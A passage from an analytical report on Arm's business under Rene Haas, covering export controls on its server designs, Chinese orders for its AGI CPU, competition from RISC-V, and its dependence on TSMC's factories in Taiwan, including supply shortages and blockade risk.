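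The main test for a finished chip is Total Processing Performance, and the largest AGI CPU scores less than a tenth of the main threshold. A core design can therefore be too powerful to license even though a chip with 136 copies of that core is well within the limit for chips. Arm's annual report mentions thresholds for high-performance computing separately from those for "advanced compute", which is consistent with this difference between designs and chips.

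Entry 3E002 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries, including Britain, control the same list of sensitive goods and technology. Haas has directed his public criticism mostly at American policy, but a change in that policy would not be enough to lift the controls on the Neoverse V designs, because many of Arm's engineers work in Britain.

The restriction also has an effect that does not follow from his argument. It pushes Chinese customers who want Arm's best server processor to buy the whole chip, which earns Arm more per processor and makes those customers more dependent on Arm. The restriction is likely to have the opposite effect on companies determined to build their own chips, because it gives them a reason to find a design elsewhere.

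### The orders from ByteDance and Lenovo

Caixin Global's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) identifies the first Chinese buyers of Arm's AGI chip as computer maker Lenovo and Volcano Engine, the cloud computing business of TikTok owner ByteDance. These orders have not yet affected Arm's Chinese revenue. Arm expects to begin commercial deliveries of the chip to any customer between January and March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), a Chinese report on its latest results.

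According to the same report, Arm aims for up to $2 billion in worldwide AGI CPU revenue over its fiscal years 2027 and 2028. If Chinese customers accounted for a fifth of that, they would pay Arm $400 million over the two years. That is about as much as Arm's Chinese customers now pay it in six months, and Arm's profit margin would be lower. The first orders matter mainly as a test of whether Arm can sell chips in China.

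Selling finished chips may also let Arm do business in China without going through Arm China. The exclusive right that Arm described in 2022 was for licensing its designs, and a finished chip needs no such licence. If Arm can deliver chips directly to companies like Lenovo, part of its Chinese business will no longer depend on Arm China, which it does not control.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 does not appear to block the orders, because the AGI CPU scores too low to be an advanced chip under the rule. Even if regulators counted CPUs towards the limit of 12,000,000, a data centre would need about 27,000 of the largest version to exceed it. Older controls on supercomputers and listed buyers could still require a licence for a particular sale.

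Demand for these CPUs could change indirectly, since many will work alongside GPUs. If ByteDance can no longer rent as many Nvidia chips abroad, its overseas suppliers will need fewer CPUs to run them. ByteDance might then build more data centres in China around Chinese AI chips, and those data centres would also need CPUs. Arm could gain or lose, depending on whether ByteDance can get enough Chinese AI chips and whether it pairs them with an Arm processor or a domestic one.

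### RISC-V as an alternative

RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone can use to design a processor without paying Arm. When Haas took over Arm in 2022, King reported that RISC-V was gaining ground in China and that one of Haas's most urgent tasks was to keep customers away from such alternatives.

Chinese organisations have since produced RISC-V designs for servers as well as for simple devices. Alibaba's research division said it would begin delivering the C930, a server-class core, in March 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, a project that publishes the code of its processors. The project's engineers chose Arm's Neoverse N2 as the performance target for their third generation. The N2 is in the family of server designs one step below Neoverse V, so the project is trying to match the kind of core that Arm can still license in China.

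American restrictions probably strengthened Alibaba's interest in RISC-V, but they did not create it. Alibaba introduced its first powerful RISC-V core in July 2019, well before it was refused a license for Arm's best design. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which may have encouraged Chinese companies to look for alternatives, but work on Alibaba's core must have started before then. Alibaba was offering its own server core little more than two years after the refusal, but this supports Haas less than it first seems to, because the company was already developing RISC-V cores.

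A new design may also have few users. In Arm's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Haas pointed out that Xiaomi, one of China's largest phone makers, had built its new XRING O1 chip on an Arm compute subsystem. The record licensing demand later that year is further evidence that Chinese chip designers were still choosing Arm. Royalties are weaker evidence because they come from designs that customers chose years ago, so if Chinese companies were leaving for RISC-V, new licences would fall first.

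Arm relies on its software to compete with RISC-V, and counts more than 22 million developers who write for its processors. This protects Arm well in phones, where thousands of independent companies would have to change their programs. It protects Arm less in data centres, where a company like Alibaba controls much of the software it runs and can convert it without waiting for others.

Data centres can change processors quickly, as Arm's own success shows. According to 凤凰网, Arm-based processors rose from 15 per cent of servers at the largest cloud companies in 2024 to more than half in 2025. Much of that increase came from Nvidia, which had paired its previous generation of GPUs with processors from Arm's competitors before switching to its own Arm-based CPU, as Haas explained in the July 2025 call. Arm had also spent more than a decade preparing server software for the change. RISC-V does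 not yet have comparable software, but a large Chinese supplier of AI chips could increase its use in the same way by pairing those chips with a RISC-V processor.

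## Dependence on TSMC and Taiwan

Besides relying on Arm China, which it does not control, to reach most of its Chinese customers, Arm depends on factories in Taiwan that it does not own. Haas acknowledged the dependence on Taiwan on 2 June 2026 in a keynote at Computex, the annual computer trade show in Taipei. "Without Taiwan, there really is no Arm," he said, according to a transcript of the broadcast *【原音呈現LIVE】安謀執行長Rene Haas 發表主題演講* (2026). He said Taiwan has built about 250 billion Arm-based chips, more than any other region, and makes every Arm server processor, including the AGI CPU.

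Haas was thanking his hosts, but he also needed their help, and he had met TSMC's chief executive the day before. He overstated Taiwan's role in places. PR Times' *Arm CEO Haas* (2026) reports that he also credited Taiwan with the chips in Tesla's cars, although Samsung of South Korea had for years made Tesla's main self-driving chips. His remark about servers matters more, because Arm expects most of its growth to come from data centres.

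Seven weeks earlier, Haas had called for "fabs on every continent" and "equipment makers on every continent". He told Semafor's conference that chip shortages were holding back industry worldwide, and that manufacturing rather than demand was limiting sales of Arm's own chip. Semafor pointed out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a long stoppage there would delay new factories everywhere. Haas compared chips to energy, which countries like to produce for themselves.

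The comparison is limited because a country with its own wind farms can keep generating electricity when trade stops, while a fab needs a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts from abroad. A fab on every continent would protect against the loss of any one factory, but it would not make any continent self-sufficient.

### TSMC's share of advanced chips

Semafor puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent but does not define "advanced". A 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association gave a similar figure, but it was based on where factories are located rather than on one company's sales. The figure covered logic chips, which process data, made on manufacturing processes below 10 nanometres. TSMC similarly counts processes of 7 nanometres and below as advanced. These process names once referred to the size of features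 on a chip but are now mainly labels for successive generations.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres | 2019 | 92% |
| TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, old and new processes | Second quarter of 2025 | About 70% |
| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue from 7 nanometres and below | Third quarter of 2025 | 74% |

The first figure dates from 2019. Since then, TSMC has opened an advanced factory in Arizona, Intel has introduced newer processes, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometre chips. For the AGI CPU, however, the broad category matters less than the 3-nanometre process that Arm chose. Samsung is the only other foundry with a process called 3-nanometre, and a chip designed for one company's process needs extensive redesign before another can make it.

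### Why TSMC leads

On the All-In Podcast in September 2025, Haas attributed Intel's decline partly to its decision about a decade earlier not to invest in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at the rate TSMC did. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers, and EUV light can print finer lines because its wavelength is much shorter than that of the light in earlier machines.

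He then described a cycle in which companies with the most demanding designs, such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, take them to the best factory. TSMC gets better by making those chips, while Intel and Samsung miss the chance to learn from them, so the next generation of designs goes to TSMC as well. Zuhair quotes him in *ARM CEO Rene Haas Claims That Time Has Punished Intel* as saying that when a company falls behind, "the cycle gets on top of you".

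The cycle explains more than EUV does. Intel put about $4 billion into ASML in 2012, partly to speed up EUV development, but was slow to use the technology in its factories. Samsung began EUV production in 2018, slightly before TSMC, but still lost ground.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, explains why each customer has good reason to stay with TSMC, even if all of them would benefit from a strong competitor. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and the chip is a small part of the cost of a finished system, so a designer who moves to a cheaper foundry saves little and risks a late or faulty product.

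The cost of a fab also favours concentration. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, which the owner must pay for whether or not orders arrive. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 240,000 wafers a year. Its annual cost of $4 billion comes to about $16,700 per wafer when the fab is full and $33,300 when it is half full. If the industry spread the same orders over more sites, each would run further below capacity, and governments or customers would have to pay the difference.

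### How Haas would spread production

Haas wants governments to pay a good part of it. In January 2025 he told Campbell that the United States would need a second, third and fourth CHIPS Act. The original act, passed in 2022, set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States. Four rounds of that size would total $156 billion, about three years of TSMC's investment at the $52–56 billion it planned for 2026. Haas is right about the scale, although a subsidy only has to cover enough of the extra cost of an American site to persuade a company to build there.

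On the All-In Podcast, Haas also suggested that American companies pool capital for long projects, with help from universities and private equity. He had lived in China and admired its industrial policy because it outlasts an election cycle. But a company that pays nothing would still benefit from a new foundry, and Haas did not say how he would get competitors to contribute.

Haas thought money would not be enough because the United States was also no longer used to running factories at this level. At TSMC, engineers and technicians must be ready at any hour when a production line stops. Jobs there are prestigious in Taiwan, whereas young Americans tend to see factory work as blue-collar. He wanted universities to teach manufacturing as a discipline, and noted that Carnegie Mellon had brought back classes in chip design.

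Haas would also like Intel to become a second source for Arm's chips. He told Semafor that it was "paramount" for Intel to catch up with TSMC, and that Arm "would love" Intel to build its chips if it did. Arm has prepared its designs for 18A, Intel's most advanced process at the time, but in March 2026 Haas told Thompson that nobody had yet built an Arm-based chip on it. SoftBank, Arm's parent, invested $2 billion in Intel in August 2025, so it also stands to gain from Intel's recovery.

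### Morris Chang's objection and the Arizona factories

Campbell raised a criticism made by TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who has long doubted that the United States can bring chip manufacturing back. In a 2022 Brookings Institution podcast, Chang said that making chips there cost about 50 per cent more than in Taiwan, and called the American effort "a wasteful, expensive exercise in futility". Haas replied that more public funding was needed. That answers only part of the objection, because higher wages and supply costs recur every year after a grant has helped to build a factory.

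TSMC's first Arizona fab has done better than Chang's remarks suggest. It began volume production on a 4-nanometre process in late 2024, and TSMC reported that the proportion of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan. In July 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said chips from Arizona cost her company between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. The difference in TSMC's own costs may not be the same, but AMD was evidently willing to pay the higher price.

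Arm has less room to absorb such an increase on the AGI CPU than on its designs. *Arm's Shift From Royalties to Silicon Manufacturing Could Reshape Chip Economics* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Arm expects a gross margin in the high 30s or low 40s per cent on the first version. At 40 per cent, $100 of sales would bring $40 of gross profit after $60 of costs. If those costs rose by 10 per cent and the price stayed the same, the profit would fall by 15 per cent, to $34. Arm could afford this, but it would have to value a second location enough to accept the lower profit.

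For now it has no such choice. The AGI CPU needs a 3-nanometre process, and as of January 2026, TSMC planned to start 3-nanometre volume production in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Stratechery noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Intel began volume production on 18A in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors, but in April 2026 Semafor still described it as some way behind TSMC.

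### What changed when Arm began selling chips

When Arm only licensed designs, a shortage of factory capacity could reduce its royalties, but Arm had no chips to deliver. Shortages still affect its royalties. In the quarter to September 2026, when expensive memory held back phone sales, royalties were about $51 million below analysts' expectations, according to *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026).

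For the AGI CPU, Arm has to secure wafers from TSMC as well as packaging, testing and substrates, the small boards that connect each chip to the rest of the computer. The server also needs memory to run. The scarcest of these items limits how many processors can be used. If Arm had wafers for 100,000 processors and substrates for 80,000, but its customers could find memory for only 60,000, only 60,000 could go into use.

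In March 2026 Haas worried more about memory than about TSMC. He told Thompson that a custom-chip partner had helped Arm get space on TSMC's crowded 3-nanometre lines and could obtain more. Arm was selling only the processor, so buyers had to find their own memory, but he said Arm would still have forecast higher sales if more memory had been available. Most of the world's memory comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and America's Micron, so more capacity at TSMC would not have removed that limit.

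By June Arm was more closely involved in both problems. When Cherney asked how Arm would secure enough wafers, Haas mentioned his meeting with TSMC's chief executive and Socionext, a Japanese company that helps others design custom chips. He said Socionext was "able to get wafers" and "able to get packaging". Socionext is probably the partner he did not name in March. An established TSMC customer can help a newcomer obtain capacity, but the chips still come from the same factories in Taiwan. Arm was also working with Oracle and Microsoft to make sure there was enough memory.

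Demand had outgrown supply by then, and Arm's forecasts followed supply. The table's November entries come from 羅, and those for earlier months come from 金融界's *CPU文艺复兴”正在上演! Arm(ARM.US)更有信心兑现20亿美元展望，AI智能体掀起CPU需求巨浪* (2026), which reports on an interview Haas gave television host Jim Cramer in September.

| Month in 2026 | AGI CPU sales in view for fiscal 2027 and 2028 | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| March | $1 billion | Arranged for that amount |
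| May | $1 billion, although demand exceeded $2 billion | Extra supply not yet arranged |
| July | More than $1 billion | Haas more confident of obtaining it |
| September | $2 billion or more | Haas much more confident than in July |
| November | Up to $2 billion | Arm had added supply in the previous 90 days |

According to Ehsan, Haas told analysts in July that the outlook had improved for wafers, substrates, testing and memory. But Arm had yet to make its first commercial shipments in November.

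New factories will not help Arm meet this target. In September, according to 金融界's *Arm CEO：AI或助人类攻克癌症 芯片供应紧张成首要瓶颈* (2026), Haas said the whole industry was severely short of supply and that a fab takes two to three years to build. Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the same building time and expected capacity to increase significantly only in 2028 and 2029. Arm's fiscal year 2028 ends in March 2028. Until then, apart from what TSMC can gain by running its existing fabs more efficiently, extra wafers for Arm will mostly have to come from other customers' supply.

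Arm competes with some of its own licensees for TSMC wafers. Wang (2026), in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion*, describes Arm as competing directly for wafers and memory. Amazon, Google and Nvidia pay Arm royalties on server processors that TSMC makes. If Arm's AGI CPU replaces one of their chips on a production line, Arm gains a sale but loses a royalty and may annoy an important customer.

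### A shortage and a blockade

A shortage of capacity and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would both leave Arm without enough chips, but they call for different remedies. New capacity anywhere, including in Taiwan, eases a shortage. In a blockade or war, only factories outside Taiwan would help, and they would need packaging and testing outside Taiwan too. A shortage also builds gradually and leaves most production running, while a blockade could stop shipments within days.

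Haas has spoken mostly about shortages. When an All-In host asked whether the United States and China were destined to go to war over Taiwan, he talked about his hopes for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention Taiwan. His comparison with energy comes closest to the subject, since countries want their own energy partly because a hostile supplier could cut them off. He does not say in these interviews how Arm would keep supplying the AGI CPU if Taiwan could not export.

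Arm could still license designs during a blockade, because it can send them electronically. However, it would lose many of its royalties as licensees ran out of chips, and sales of the AGI CPU would stop. Haas expects chips to become Arm's main source of revenue, so unless some production moves out of Taiwan, his plan will make the company more vulnerable to a war over the island.

Stratechery connects this danger to export controls, which Haas has not done. It argues that China would have a strong reason to destroy TSMC's factories if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage. It recommends selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. The argument supports Haas's opposition to broad controls, but it assumes that access to chips would weigh heavily in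 Beijing's decision. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. Its customs authorities also turned away Nvidia's H200 when Washington was ready to allow it, so Beijing may not accept the dependence that is supposed to restrain it.
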